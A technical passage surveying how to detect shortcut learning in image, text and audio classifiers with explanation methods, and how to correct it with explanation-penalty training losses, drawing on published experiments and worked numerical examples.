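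A model can have a low score and still rely on the shortcut. Suppose a classifier answers "horse" only if it detects both a copyright tag and the shape of a horse. Adding the tag to photographs of cars changes no predictions, so the score is 0, yet the classifier misses every horse without a tag. The auditor should also remove the feature from inputs that have it, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the horse photographs. The score also reflects only changes in the predicted class. If a token raises the probability of pneumonia from 5% to 45%, the prediction stays the same, so it helps to record the probabilities too.

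A high score can mislead if the edit itself disturbs the model. To check, the auditor can paste a plain patch of the same size into the same place. If the patch changes about as many predictions as the token does, the model may be responding to the edit or to the loss of what the patch covers.

### A tag, a stripe and a blur

Adebayo and colleagues used the score to create test cases for explanation methods. They trained models with a *planted shortcut*, a feature that experimenters add to the training data so that they know the true reason for the model's predictions. The shortcut was a hospital tag with the letters "MGH", a pattern of vertical stripes, or a blurred background, and it appeared in only one class. The models estimated bone age from hand X-rays, graded arthritis in knee X-rays, or recognised ten breeds of dog. In the bone-age task, which had five age categories, the tag appeared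 only on X-rays of children before puberty.

Adebayo and colleagues tested four kinds of heatmap: the input gradient, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad and guided backpropagation. SmoothGrad averages the gradients of many noisy copies of the image, and guided backpropagation discards negative signals as it works backwards through the network. They compared heatmaps by structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images. They classed 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate, and above 0.75 as high.

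The table gives their results for bone age and the tag. The "ideal map" highlights only the tag.

| Heatmaps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious model and ideal map, images with the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Spurious and normal models, images without the tag | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Spurious and normal models, images with the tag | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
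| Normal model and ideal map, images with the tag | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

The top row shows whether a heatmap can confirm a shortcut the auditor already knows about. All four methods highlighted the tag fairly well. To use heatmaps this way, the auditor has to choose images that contain the suspected shortcut and explain the score for the class associated with it.

The second row represents an auditor who does not know about the shortcut and sees only images without it. Adebayo and colleagues reasoned that if the spurious model's heatmaps look like the normal model's, the auditor cannot use them to detect the shortcut.

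The last two rows concern false alarms. The normal model did not rely on the tag, but its heatmaps still somewhat resembled the ideal map. For dog breeds, the gradient was no help, since its similarity to the ideal map was 0.71 for the spurious model and 0.76 for the normal one. A highlighted tag in one of those heatmaps would not be evidence that the model used the tag.

None of the methods worked for the blur. In the bone-age task, similarity to the ideal map was only 0.13 to 0.21, even though Adebayo and colleagues knew where the blur was.

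### Concept vectors and training examples

Adebayo and colleagues also tested TCAV, a method that uses concept vectors to measure how sensitive a class is to a concept. For bone age, the ordinary concepts were six parts of the hand that a radiologist would examine, such as the wrist and the finger joints. When they included the tag or the stripe as a concept, TCAV detected that the spurious model relied on it. TCAV did not detect reliance on the blur, but it gave no false alarms for the normal model.

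When they tested only the six ordinary concepts, they found no significant difference between the spurious and normal models, so an auditor who didn't think to test the tag would get no warning from TCAV. A non-significant result doesn't prove that the scores were the same. They also considered a method that finds concepts automatically by cutting images into segments. It isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples they tried and was ineffective for the stripe and the blur.

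The last type of explanation ranked training examples by their influence on a prediction. If the model relied on the planted shortcut and the test image had it, more of the top-ranked training images had it too. This worked for all three shortcuts, including the blur, but the auditor had to choose a test image with the shortcut and notice what the top-ranked images had in common.

A common quality check for such rankings was misleading. It measures how many of the top-ranked training images have the same label as the test image. The spurious models scored higher on it than the normal ones, probably because every training image with the shortcut had the same label.

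A more recent method also highlights the relevant part of each top-ranked training image. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) tests it on a classifier trained with a patch on some of its dog pictures. As the share of dogs with the patch increased, the classifier made more mistakes on pictures of ships with the same patch, and the method's highlights increasingly fell on the patch. The highlighting could save an auditor from guessing what the training images share. But the test used only five ship pictures for each share of patched dogs, and all contained the patch, so it does not show how the method would work for an auditor without such a picture.

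### The experiment with 200 people

Heatmaps can differ in ways that people don't notice, so Adebayo and colleagues also ran an experiment with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. Participants were shown SmoothGrad heatmaps, TCAV scores, top-ranked training examples or no explanation, and rated how likely they were to recommend each dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers told one randomly chosen group, but not the other, that there might be spurious signals.

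| Median rating | Normal model, uninformed group | Normal model, informed group | Spurious model, uninformed group | Spurious model, informed group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| No explanation | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only the informed participants who used TCAV rejected the spurious model, with a median of 2. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the explanations was effective for people who did not know about the shortcut, and that even informed participants got little help from heatmaps.

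The medians do suggest a small effect in the uninformed group. With SmoothGrad or TCAV, the median rating was 3 for the spurious model and 4 for the normal one, while without explanations it was 4 for both. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and someone deciding whether to use a model needs a clearer answer.

The results may also differ for professional auditors, since 99 of the 200 participants had little or no familiarity with machine learning. TCAV's success also depended on someone having chosen the shortcut as a concept to test.

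### Do different heatmaps give a warning?

The similarity scores support this conclusion much less strongly than the experiment with people does. For three of the four methods, the heatmaps of spurious and normal models had a similarity of 0.35 to 0.39 on images without the tag, which is weak on the scale that Adebayo and colleagues use. If similar heatmaps mean no warning, heatmaps this different should count as at least some warning. Only guided backpropagation, at 0.75, clearly fits their interpretation.

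The blur results make the measure look even more doubtful. For the blur, the same three methods had similarities of 0.24 to 0.29 on ordinary images. Taken literally, this would mean that heatmaps give a better warning of a barely visible blur than of a conspicuous tag, even though these methods could not highlight the blur when it was present.

The similarity scores have no baseline. Two normal models trained with different random seeds might also produce heatmaps with a similarity of 0.37, in which case the difference would have nothing to do with the tag. Adebayo and colleagues trained five models of each kind, which would be enough to estimate this baseline. Auditors also usually have only the model they are examining. Without a normal model for comparison, they can't see that the heatmaps differ, and they may not know what a difference means.

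Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, criticise the measures for similar reasons. They compared heatmaps of pure noise with those from an invented ideal method that always highlighted what the model used. The noise scored 0.996 on the measure for unknown shortcuts and the ideal method scored 0.991, so the measure hardly distinguished them. Adebayo and colleagues had reported similarities close to zero for random images, so the scores probably depend heavily on how researchers prepare the heatmaps. The scores also have different units for heatmaps, concepts and training examples, so they cannot be used to compare the methods.

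### Letting a classifier read the explanations

Cardozo and colleagues replaced the similarity measures with a classifier that takes one explanation and predicts whether it came from a spurious or a normal model. For each planted shortcut, they trained 100 spurious and 100 normal models, used 70 of each to train the classifier, and tested it on explanations from the other 60. The classifier's accuracy is the *Explainer Divergence Score*. A score of 50% means the classifier did no better than guessing.

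The models recognised shapes in two sets of simple computer-generated images, dSprites and 3dshapes. The shortcut was a small square, a stripe, or noise over the whole image.

| Classifier accuracy (%) | dSprites: square | dSprites: stripe | dSprites: noise | 3dshapes: square | 3dshapes: stripe | 3dshapes: noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps (integrated gradients) | 79.9 | 83.1 | 71.7 | 100 | 99.6 | 98.7 |
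| Influential training examples | 88.7 | 88.1 | 79.5 | 67.5 | 86.7 | 70.3 |
| Concepts | 71.5 | 70.7 | 74.4 | 59.5 | 72.0 | 56.9 |

All the explanations contained some information about the shortcut, although the best method depended on the images. On 3dshapes, even heatmaps for images without the shortcut, from classes unrelated to it, were enough for at least 98% accuracy. Cardozo and colleagues could see nothing in these heatmaps that would alert a person.

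This contradicts the idea that explanations contain no trace of a shortcut unless it is in the image, but it doesn't contradict the experiment with people. The classifier was trained on 140 models, each labeled as having the same shortcut or none. To train such a classifier, an auditor would have to plant the shortcut in many models, and so would already need to suspect it. The direct test would then take much less work.

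### Mixed results on chest X-rays

Whether heatmaps can confirm a known shortcut depends on the method and on what the shortcut looks like. In *Right for the Wrong Reason*, Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023) trained classifiers to detect an enlarged heart in chest X-rays. They added a hospital tag, bright vertical lines or a slanted dark area to between 0 and 100% of the positive training images. They used the same proportion in the test data, so accuracy rose with that proportion and was nearly perfect at 100%.

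To evaluate the heatmaps, Sun and colleagues used only images for which adding the shortcut changed the prediction, so they knew the model was using it. They measured how much of the shortcut fell within the 10% of pixels with the highest attributions. They also checked whether the heatmap changed when they added or removed the shortcut.

SHAP did best among the methods that explain an existing model. It was extremely good at finding the tag but had trouble with the bright lines. Sun and colleagues think this is because SHAP scores patches of the image, and a small tag is more likely to fit inside one patch. Attri-Net, a classifier that computes its predictions from its own heatmaps, did best overall. It was the only method to show the bright lines in a way that people could interpret, but it replaces the model, so an auditor can't use it to find out what an existing one relies on.

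Guided backpropagation highlighted the shortcuts about equally whether or not the classifier relied on them. This may explain why, in the bone-age experiment, it had both the best score for the known tag and the most false alarms. A method that highlights any conspicuous mark will do well on a test that includes only spurious models.

### Planted words in text

Explanation methods for text can disagree completely about a word. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) give an example of a film review in which one method gave "eastwood" the highest score of any word and two others gave it the lowest. To find out which methods to trust, they planted shortcuts in three datasets of film reviews and online comments. The shortcut could be one new word that indicated the label, a word that indicated it only if another was present, or two words whose order determined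 it.

They then checked that the models had learned the shortcut. On test examples whose labels depended only on the planted words, models trained with the shortcut were at least 99.7% accurate, while models trained without it were 50% accurate. Accuracy on the original test data fell by no more than 0.6 points on average, so ordinary testing would not have revealed the shortcut.

The table shows precision on short film reviews. Precision is the share of planted words among the top-ranked words, counting only the top word for a one-word shortcut and the top two for a pair. The LSTM is an older type of network that processes words in sequence.

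| Method | BERT, one word | BERT, ordered pair | LSTM, one word | LSTM, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the gradient | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.51 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| LIME with 3,000 perturbations | 0.98 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.85 |

The length of the gradient found the ordered pair almost perfectly for BERT but only about half of it for the LSTM. Multiplying the gradient by the input worked well for the LSTM but badly for BERT. A method's results on one-word shortcuts also did not predict its results on pairs.

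Small details mattered as much as the choice of method. When Bastings and colleagues averaged the components of BERT's gradient instead of taking its length, precision on the one-word shortcut fell from 0.99 to about 0.42, probably because positive and negative components cancelled out. Precision also depended similarly on the baseline for integrated gradients. On long film reviews with a one-word shortcut, it was 0.99 with BERT's symbol for a hidden word, 0.59 with zeros and 0.28 with the symbol that fills empty space.

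Each of these figures comes from a single trained model, and BERT is small compared with current language models. But the procedure is useful in any audit. Before relying on a heatmap, an auditor can plant a shortcut similar to the suspected one in a copy of the training data, train the same kind of model on that copy, and check which method finds the planted shortcut.

### Huskies, wolves and snow

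An earlier experiment gave a much more encouraging result. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, the paper that introduced LIME, deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. In the 20 training photographs, every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 new photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light area at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

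Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning looked at ten of the classifier's predictions. The classifier labeled eight photographs correctly and got two wrong, a husky on snow and a wolf without snow. The students answered questions about the classifier, then saw the same photographs with LIME explanations and answered the questions again.

| Students (out of 27) | Before explanations | After explanations |
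|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 | 3 |
| Mentioned snow or the background as a possible feature | 12 | 25 |

Nobody had told these students about the snow, so the result shows that people can sometimes discover a shortcut from heatmaps. But the conditions were favourable, because snow is easy to recognise, it appeared in about half of the photographs, and both of the classifier's mistakes suggested it was relying on snow. When asked how they thought the classifier worked, 12 of the students mentioned snow before they had seen an explanation.

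Ribeiro and colleagues also had no group that answered the questions twice without explanations, so some of the lost trust could have come from a second look at the mistakes. They had no sound classifier for comparison either, so we can't tell whether the explanations would also have made students distrust a good model. The experiment by Adebayo and colleagues had both controls, so it is better evidence about how people choose between sound and defective models. The husky experiment shows how much explanations can help when the right photographs make the shortcut obvious.

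Comparing two models may make the task easier. Ribeiro and colleagues trained two classifiers to distinguish online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. The first used all the words, while the second excluded many that would not generalise, such as authors' names. The first was more accurate on posts from the same collection (94.0% compared with 88.6%) but less accurate on websites about the two subjects (57.3% compared with 69.0%). Crowd workers who saw explanations of both usually picked the second, even though it was less accurate on posts from the original collection.

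### Coughs in happy speech

In audio, a heatmap can show when the sound that influenced the model occurred. In *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models*, Bolaños, Pepino and colleagues (2025) added coughs to a collection of emotional speech, but only in recordings labelled "happy". A model trained on the original recordings had an AUC of 0.761 for recognising happy speech. With the coughs, the AUC rose to 0.943.

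To explain a prediction, they divided the recording into tenth-of-a-second pieces and made many copies, each with different pieces silenced. They ran the model on each copy, then trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, to predict the model's score from which pieces were silenced. The pieces most useful for predicting the score got the highest importance.

This method ranked the pieces with coughing above the others, with an average AUC of 0.92. Bolaños and colleagues compared the random forest with linear regression and a version of SHAP on other sounds, such as music and barking dogs, and the random forest did best. But they tried only the random forest on the coughs, so we don't know whether the other methods would have found them.

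The method also gave some importance to a cough when applied to the model trained on the original recordings. Nothing in those recordings linked coughs to happiness, but an unfamiliar noise could still have affected the model's score. An auditor who sees a cough highlighted should therefore add coughs to sad and angry recordings and count how many predictions change to "happy".

Someone also has to listen to the highlighted pieces and notice what they share. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes, 2026) proposes automating part of this. Several audio-language models describe the highlighted pieces, and a language model extracts the concepts that recur. A person then decides which of these concepts might be shortcuts.

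### Newer tests on text and language models

Explanations based on a language model's internal features may also add nothing to simpler tests. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) examines whether sparse autoencoders improve probes of language models. Simple methods without autoencoders achieved similar results in identifying spurious correlations, a task for which the autoencoders had at first seemed promising. An auditor who suspects a particular shortcut may therefore not need a sparse autoencoder.

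Researchers can also change a model's activations and observe the effect on its output. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) discusses this approach for text classifiers and cites Bastings and colleagues' findings as evidence that feature attributions depend on the type of shortcut and the settings. Changing activations can show which part of a model carries the shortcut's effect, whereas the spurious score measures only the effect on the prediction.

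Editing inputs to test every candidate can take a lot of work when there are many. *UNMASK* (2026) first screens each candidate on real examples that contain the cue but whose correct label differs from the one it usually accompanies. Suppose the suspected cue is an exclamation mark, which usually accompanies positive reviews, and a classifier mislabels as positive 20% of negative reviews with exclamation marks (10 of 50) and 10% of those without (50 of 500). Under a one-sided test, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 1.5% of the time, so the cue would pass a screen at the usual 5% level.

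The cue is still only a candidate, because negative reviews with exclamation marks may be harder to classify for another reason, such as sarcasm. *UNMASK* therefore generates counterfactual examples for the cues that pass. Here, the auditor would add exclamation marks to negative reviews without changing the words and check whether the predictions change.

*UNMASK* runs its screen on the training data, so it could miss a shortcut in a model that has memorised its training examples. The Squares network had memorised all its counterexamples, so such a screen would have found no errors and dropped the shortcut before the direct test. The auditor should use held-out examples instead. If very few of them contradict the shortcut, the auditor should skip the screen and edit the inputs directly.

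## Correcting a model by penalising its explanations

If a model relies on a shortcut that predicts the label as well as the core feature does in the training data, retraining on the same data won't correct it. One remedy is to mark the irrelevant parts of each input, then retrain the model with a penalty that grows when its explanations highlight those parts.

### The right-for-the-right-reasons loss

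A *loss* is the quantity that training minimises. Ross and colleagues proposed one that adds up three terms:

- prediction error: −Σ_n Σ_k y_nk log ŷ_nk
- explanation penalty: λ₁ Σ_n Σ_d (A_nd g_nd)², where g_nd = ∂(Σ_k log ŷ_nk)/∂x_nd
- weight decay: λ₂ Σ_i θ_i²

In the prediction error, y_nk is 1 if example n belongs to class k and 0 otherwise, and ŷ_nk is the model's probability for that class. This term is small when the model gives the correct classes high probabilities.

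In the explanation penalty, g_nd is the gradient of the sum of the log probabilities of all the classes with respect to input feature d of example n. The mask A_nd is 1 if an annotator marked that feature as irrelevant and 0 otherwise, so the penalty counts only gradients on those marked irrelevant. Squaring makes positive and negative gradients count equally.

Weight decay penalises large weights θ_i and tends to make the model's output change more smoothly. The developer chooses λ₁ and λ₂, which set the strength of the two penalties.

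Ross and colleagues could instead have rewarded large gradients on relevant features, but nobody knows in advance how large those gradients should be. They also preferred a penalty to deleting the masked features because annotators make mistakes. The masks can differ between examples, and an example without a mask adds nothing to the penalty, so people don't have to annotate every example.

### One training step

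Suppose a logistic model has a core feature x₁ and a shortcut x₂. It predicts the positive class with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Both weights are 1. For a training example x = (1, 1) with a positive label, z = 2 and p = 0.881. The mask marks x₂ as irrelevant.

With two classes, the penalised gradient is

∂[log p + log(1 − p)]/∂x₂ = w₂(1 − 2p) = −0.762.

With λ₁ = 0.2, the explanation penalty is 0.2 × 0.762² = 0.116, close to the prediction error of −log 0.881 = 0.127. The next table shows how quickly each term rises with each weight when λ₂ = 0.0001.

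| Term | Slope for w₁ | Slope for w₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | −0.119 | −0.119 |
| Explanation penalty | 0.064 | 0.296 |
| Weight decay | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |
| Total | −0.055 | 0.177 |

Gradient descent changes each weight in the direction that lowers the total. With a step size of 1, the weights become 1.055 and 0.823. Without the explanation penalty, both would have risen to 1.119. The penalty therefore makes the model rely more on x₁, even if the two features are identical in the training data.

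The penalty also slowed the growth of w₁, although the mask did not cover x₁. The penalised gradient w₂(1 − 2p) is zero when p = 0.5, so training can reduce it either by lowering w₂ or by making the model less certain. This is one reason not to make λ₁ too large. Ross and colleagues found that when λ₁ is too large, the model does no better than guessing.

### Decoy MNIST

Ross and colleagues tested the loss on Decoy MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with a small grey square in a random corner of each image. In the training images, the brightness of the square is 255 − 25y for the digit y, so a 0 has a white square and a 9 has a nearly black one. In the test images, the brightness is random.

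Their network scored 96% on new images when trained and tested on ordinary digits. On Decoy MNIST, it scored 99.6% on the training images but only 55% on the test images. When they masked the squares and added the explanation penalty, test accuracy returned to the level for ordinary digits. The weight decay was the same in both cases, so it can't explain the improvement. The penalty also worked on the mixture of flower and tumour measurements, where the penalised network was about equally accurate with and without the flower measurements.

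Choosing λ₁ is difficult because developers usually pick such settings by accuracy on validation data, which can favour a model that still uses the shortcut. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the penalty is about as large as the prediction error. Results changed little when this target was missed by a factor of ten.

Ross and colleagues also examined how many masks the method needs, using tiny images that a network could classify by either of two rules: the four corners had the same colour, or three pixels in the top row all had different colours. The network always learned the corner rule. To make it switch, they had to mask the corners in about 1,000 images, or 5% of the data. When they included masked images in every training batch, 50 were enough.

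### Training a series of models without masks

When nobody can supply masks, Ross and colleagues train a series of models that use different features. They train the first without an explanation penalty. For each training example, they mask the features whose gradients in that model are at least 67% as large as the largest one, then train a second model with these masks. They add to the masks the features that the second model relies on, train another model, and repeat until accuracy drops or the explanations stop changing. An expert chooses among these models.

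On the tiny images, the first model used the corners, the second used the top row, and the third did no better than chance. On Decoy MNIST, the second model was as accurate as a network trained on ordinary digits, although nobody had marked the squares. Some later models used the squares again. On the posts about Christianity and atheism, the important words changed from model to model, but test accuracy was unstable.

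The order of the models doesn't indicate which one is right. If the first model uses the core feature, the procedure will push the second one towards a shortcut. The expert also has to judge the models mostly by their explanations, because test data without the shortcut are often unavailable.

### Contextual decomposition and patches on skin

Later methods keep the structure of the loss but replace the input gradient. *Interpretations are Useful* (Rieger, Singh and colleagues, 2019) uses *contextual decomposition*, which scores a group of features together and so can include their interactions. It splits the output of each layer into a part β that comes from the group and a remainder γ. If the group is x₁ alone and a layer computes 2x₁ + 3x₂ for the input (1, 4), the output of 14 splits into β = 2 and γ = 12. Further rules split the outputs of nonlinear layers. The penalty is the difference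 between the final β and a target, which is zero for an irrelevant group.

Penalising contextual decomposition scores also often takes fewer computing resources than penalising input gradients. Penalising an input gradient requires computing the gradient of a gradient, which more than doubles the memory needed for training. Contextual decomposition calculates its scores while the network computes its output, and developers can retrain only the last layers of a large network.

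Rieger and colleagues applied it to the ISIC collection of skin photographs, which has 19,372 benign lesions and 2,282 malignant ones. About half of the benign photographs show a coloured patch next to the lesion, but none of the malignant ones do. A network can therefore learn that a patch means "benign".

| Training method | AUC on photographs without patches | AUC on all photographs |
|---|---|---|
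| Ordinary training | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Ordinary training without the patch photographs | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Contextual decomposition penalty | 0.89 | 0.94 |

The gradient penalty made the network worse, but it used so much memory that Rieger and colleagues could train with it only in small batches and could not try many settings, so the comparison was not entirely fair. Their own penalty did best, although leaving out the photographs with patches was nearly as good. A developer who can do without that much data may prefer this simpler solution.

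A program made the masks by dividing each photograph into segments and marking those whose colour differed substantially from typical white skin. On darker skin, this rule could mark the skin itself, and the penalty would then discourage the network from using the area it should examine.

A penalty on contextual decomposition scores can also discourage a shortcut that has no fixed location. In one test, each digit had its own colour in the training images, and the colours were inverted in the test images. Rieger and colleagues penalised the scores of single pixels, because a single pixel carries colour but not shape. Test accuracy rose from 0.2% to 31.0%, while the gradient penalty left it at 0.2%. Random guessing would give 10%, so the network had learned something about shape, though it still misclassified most images.

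A penalty can also train a model to give a feature more importance. Rieger and colleagues also trained networks to predict whether defendants would reoffend. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the ordinary network wrongly rated 47% of Black defendants and 22% of white defendants as high-risk. Hiding race from the network hardly changed these rates. Training it to give more importance to race and its interactions with other features lowered them to 39% and 20%, with about the same accuracy. The rates may have fallen because the other features have different meanings in the two groups.

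Shao, Skryagin and colleagues (2021), in *Right for Better Reasons*, build the penalty from influence functions, which estimate how a trained model would change if its training data changed. Input gradients treat the model as fixed, even though the penalty is meant to change it. Shao and colleagues report that their method corrects a classifier considerably faster than input gradients and gives better explanations afterwards.

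### Correcting explanations during training

Masks can also be created between rounds of training. In interactive correction, a developer trains a model for a while and shows a person some predictions with their explanations. The person marks the regions that the model should not have used, and these marks become masks for the next round of training.

Schramowski and colleagues applied this idea to plant disease in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* (2020). The task was to tell healthy leaves from leaves with dark spots caused by an infection. Ordinary networks used the nutrient solution behind the leaf, so they did poorly outside the laboratory.

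*Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (Heo, Piratla and colleagues, 2023) later compared several penalties on the same plant data, replacing the background of every test image with a uniform colour. An ordinary network was 71.3% accurate on average and 54.8% accurate on the worse of the two classes. A gradient penalty on the background raised these figures to 72.4% and 68.2%. The average hardly changed because accuracy on the other class fell from about 88% to 77%.

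Interactive correction depends on the person noticing the mistake. In the experiment by Adebayo and colleagues, heatmaps rarely led people to reject a model that relied on a shortcut, even when they knew there might be one. A plant scientist may do better with leaves, because it is easy to see whether a heatmap highlights the leaf or the background.

### Boxes instead of exact outlines

Outlining every object exactly takes a long time. Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023), in *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, tested whether rectangles around the objects are enough. They used two large collections of everyday photographs, PASCAL VOC 2007 and MS COCO 2014, whereas most earlier studies used simple or artificial images.

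A rectangle around a bicycle also contains some of the street. Some losses reward a model for spreading its attributions evenly over the rectangle, which encourages it to use the street as well. Rao and colleagues proposed an *energy loss* that avoids this by maximising

(positive attribution inside the box) / (all positive attribution).

If the positive attributions add up to 6 inside the box and 2 outside, the score is 0.75. The model can concentrate on the bicycle or any other part of the box without lowering its score. Models trained this way reportedly focused on the objects themselves, and the method reportedly still worked when the boxes were inaccurate or only 1% of the training images had them.

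Another experiment used a version of the Waterbirds data in which every training photograph of a landbird has a land background and every training photograph of a waterbird has a water background. Boxes on a small number of photographs improved accuracy on test photographs that mixed birds and backgrounds. The training data contained no counterexamples, so the information that the bird mattered had to come from the boxes.

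The energy loss measures only the share of attribution that falls inside the box. If the attribution inside the box rises from 6 to 18 and the attribution outside stays at 2, the score improves from 0.75 to 0.9, but the background contributes as much to the output as before. A better score therefore doesn't show that the model has stopped using the background.

### Zero gradients at the training points

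The main objection to gradient penalties is that a gradient describes the model only very close to one input. Let s be a shortcut that is 0 when a patch is absent and 1 when it is present, and suppose that a model's output depends on it as

f(s) = 3s² − 2s³, with gradient f′(s) = 6s(1 − s).

| s | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 0 | 0.156 | 0.5 | 0.844 | 1 |
| Gradient | 0 | 1.125 | 1.5 | 1.125 | 0 |

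The training data contain only s = 0 and s = 1, where the gradient is zero, so the penalty is also zero. Yet adding the patch changes the output from 0 to 1. The model relies completely on the shortcut, and the penalty does nothing to correct this.

Heo and colleagues saw a milder form of this in a small network with two input features, one of them irrelevant. The boundary between the classes ran in the right direction at the training points, as the penalty required. It curved between and beyond those points, so the irrelevant feature still affected the answers there. Strong weight decay straightened the boundary.

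Weight decay helps because it limits how sharply the output can bend. In the example above, the gradient has to rise from 0 to 1.5 and fall back to 0. If the gradient could change by no more than 0.4 per unit of s, the output could change by at most 0.1 between s = 0 and s = 1. But weight decay smooths the model's response to every feature, so it can also prevent the model from using a core feature properly. Heo and colleagues studied Gaussian processes, a statistical method for fitting curves, and proved that even with zero gradients at all the training points, the output can change with the irrelevant feature unless the method strongly favours smooth curves.

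### Perturbing the masked features

Their remedy is to change the masked features during training and require the model to keep giving the right answer. For an example x with label y and mask A, the loss is

ℓ(f(x), y) + α max ℓ(f(x + Aε), y).

Here ℓ is the prediction error, α sets the weight of the second part, and the maximum is taken over all changes ε in which no feature moves by more than κ. In the patch example, a κ of 1 lets training replace s = 0 with s = 1, so a model that relies on the patch gives wrong answers and has a high loss. With a κ of 0.1, the output changes only from 0 to 0.028, and the model still relies on the patch. The developer therefore has to choose a κ that covers the changes the model will encounter in use.

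Software can't usually find the worst change exactly. Heo and colleagues tried averaging over random changes, using gradients to search for a bad change, and computing a guaranteed limit on the outputs. The guaranteed limits work well only for small networks, because they become too loose in larger ones.

Perturbations are less effective when there are many masked features. Suppose D masked features all equal the correct output, and the core feature equals it plus noise of variance 1/K. If training adds random noise of variance 1 to each masked feature, a linear model gives the core feature a weight of K/(D + K). With K = 10, this weight is 0.91 for one masked feature but only 0.10 for 90, because the added noise mostly cancels when the model averages that many features. A gradient penalty doesn't have this problem, so Heo and colleagues combined the two methods.

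They tested the combination on four datasets. On a small set of ImageNet photographs with irrelevant regions marked, it reduced the network's relative sensitivity to those regions more than either method did alone. The table covers the other three datasets, including a harder version of Decoy MNIST in which the decoy fills half of the image and can appear on either side of the digit. Each cell gives the average accuracy across classes, followed by worst-group accuracy. For the digits and leaves, the groups are the classes.

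| Training method | Digits (%) | Leaves (%) | Skin lesions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 15.1 / 10.5 | 71.3 / 54.8 | 77.3 / 55.9 |
| Gradient penalty | 72.5 / 46.2 | 72.4 / 68.2 | 76.4 / 60.2 |
| Perturbations found by search | 67.6 / 51.4 | 79.8 / 78.5 | 78.7 / 64.4 |
| Both | 96.9 / 95.8 | 79.4 / 76.7 | 79.6 / 67.5 |

The combination made the largest difference on the digits, where half of every image was irrelevant. On the leaves, perturbations alone were at least as good as the combination. The leaf test also resembles the training method, since both change the background.

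The results for skin lesions look less favourable when we separate the groups.

| Training method | Benign, no patch (%) | Benign, with patch (%) | Malignant (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 55.9 | 96.5 | 79.6 |
| Gradient penalty | 67.1 | 99.0 | 63.2 |
| Contextual decomposition penalty | 72.1 | 98.9 | 62.2 |
| Perturbations and gradient penalty | 69.6 | 98.8 | 70.4 |

All three corrections reduced false alarms on benign lesions without a patch, but the corrected networks also missed more cancers. With the gradient penalty, the share of missed cancers rose from about 20% to 37%. Some of this increase was expected, because a network that treats a missing patch as a sign of cancer will detect more cancers, including some it can't otherwise recognise. A clinic could lower the threshold for reporting cancer, though this would cause more false alarms, and it should check the results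 for each group before using the corrected model.

### Penalising the gradient in a region

*Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla, 2025) again uses the gradient, but penalises its largest value in a region around each training example, where only the masked features vary. In the patch example, the gradient is 0 at s = 0 but reaches 0.54 at s = 0.1, so a region of radius 0.1 is enough to produce a penalty. If the gradient is never larger than δ within a distance r of the example, the output can't change by more than δr there. The penalty still doesn't control the model outside the region, so the region's size matters here too.

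They estimate the largest gradient by random sampling, by search, or by computing a guaranteed upper limit. For text, they swap suspicious words instead of making small numerical changes. In their text experiment, they put "spielberg" in front of every positive film review in the training data and "jonah" in front of every negative one, then inserted one of the two words at random in the test reviews. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

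| Training method | Decoy MNIST (%) | Skin lesions (%) | Leaves (%) | Film reviews (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 22.4 | 51.7 | 52.5 | 0.1 |
| Gradient penalty at the example | 85.4 | 63.0 | 64.8 | 64.7 |
| Perturbations (guaranteed limit) and gradient penalty | 88.1 | 70.9 | 76.0 | – |
| Region penalty, random sampling | 88.9 | 78.2 | 66.5 | 74.0 |
| Region penalty, search | 89.5 | 66.7 | 79.2 | 83.0 |
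| Region penalty, guaranteed limit | 94.7 | 71.5 | 82.3 | – |

On every dataset, at least one version of the region penalty did better than the older methods, but no version was best on all the datasets. Results also varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 29 points for random sampling on the leaves. The guaranteed limit gave the best results on two datasets, but its accuracy fell rapidly when Ghitu and colleagues changed the number of layers in the network, and they did not use it for BERT.

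They also found that weight decay may have contributed to earlier successes. On Decoy MNIST, the accuracy of the older methods depended strongly on the amount of weight decay and hardly at all on how many images had masks. This supports the objection by Heo and colleagues that gradient penalties need a smooth model. It doesn't show that the penalties are useless, since Ross and colleagues kept weight decay constant and still saw a large improvement when they added masks.

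Errors in the masks mattered more than missing masks. Oversized masks did the most damage because they covered part of the core feature, while undersized masks had little effect. The region penalty could work with masks on only 20% of the training examples. An annotator with limited time is therefore better off marking fewer examples carefully and leaving doubtful pixels unmarked.

### Marking the right reason

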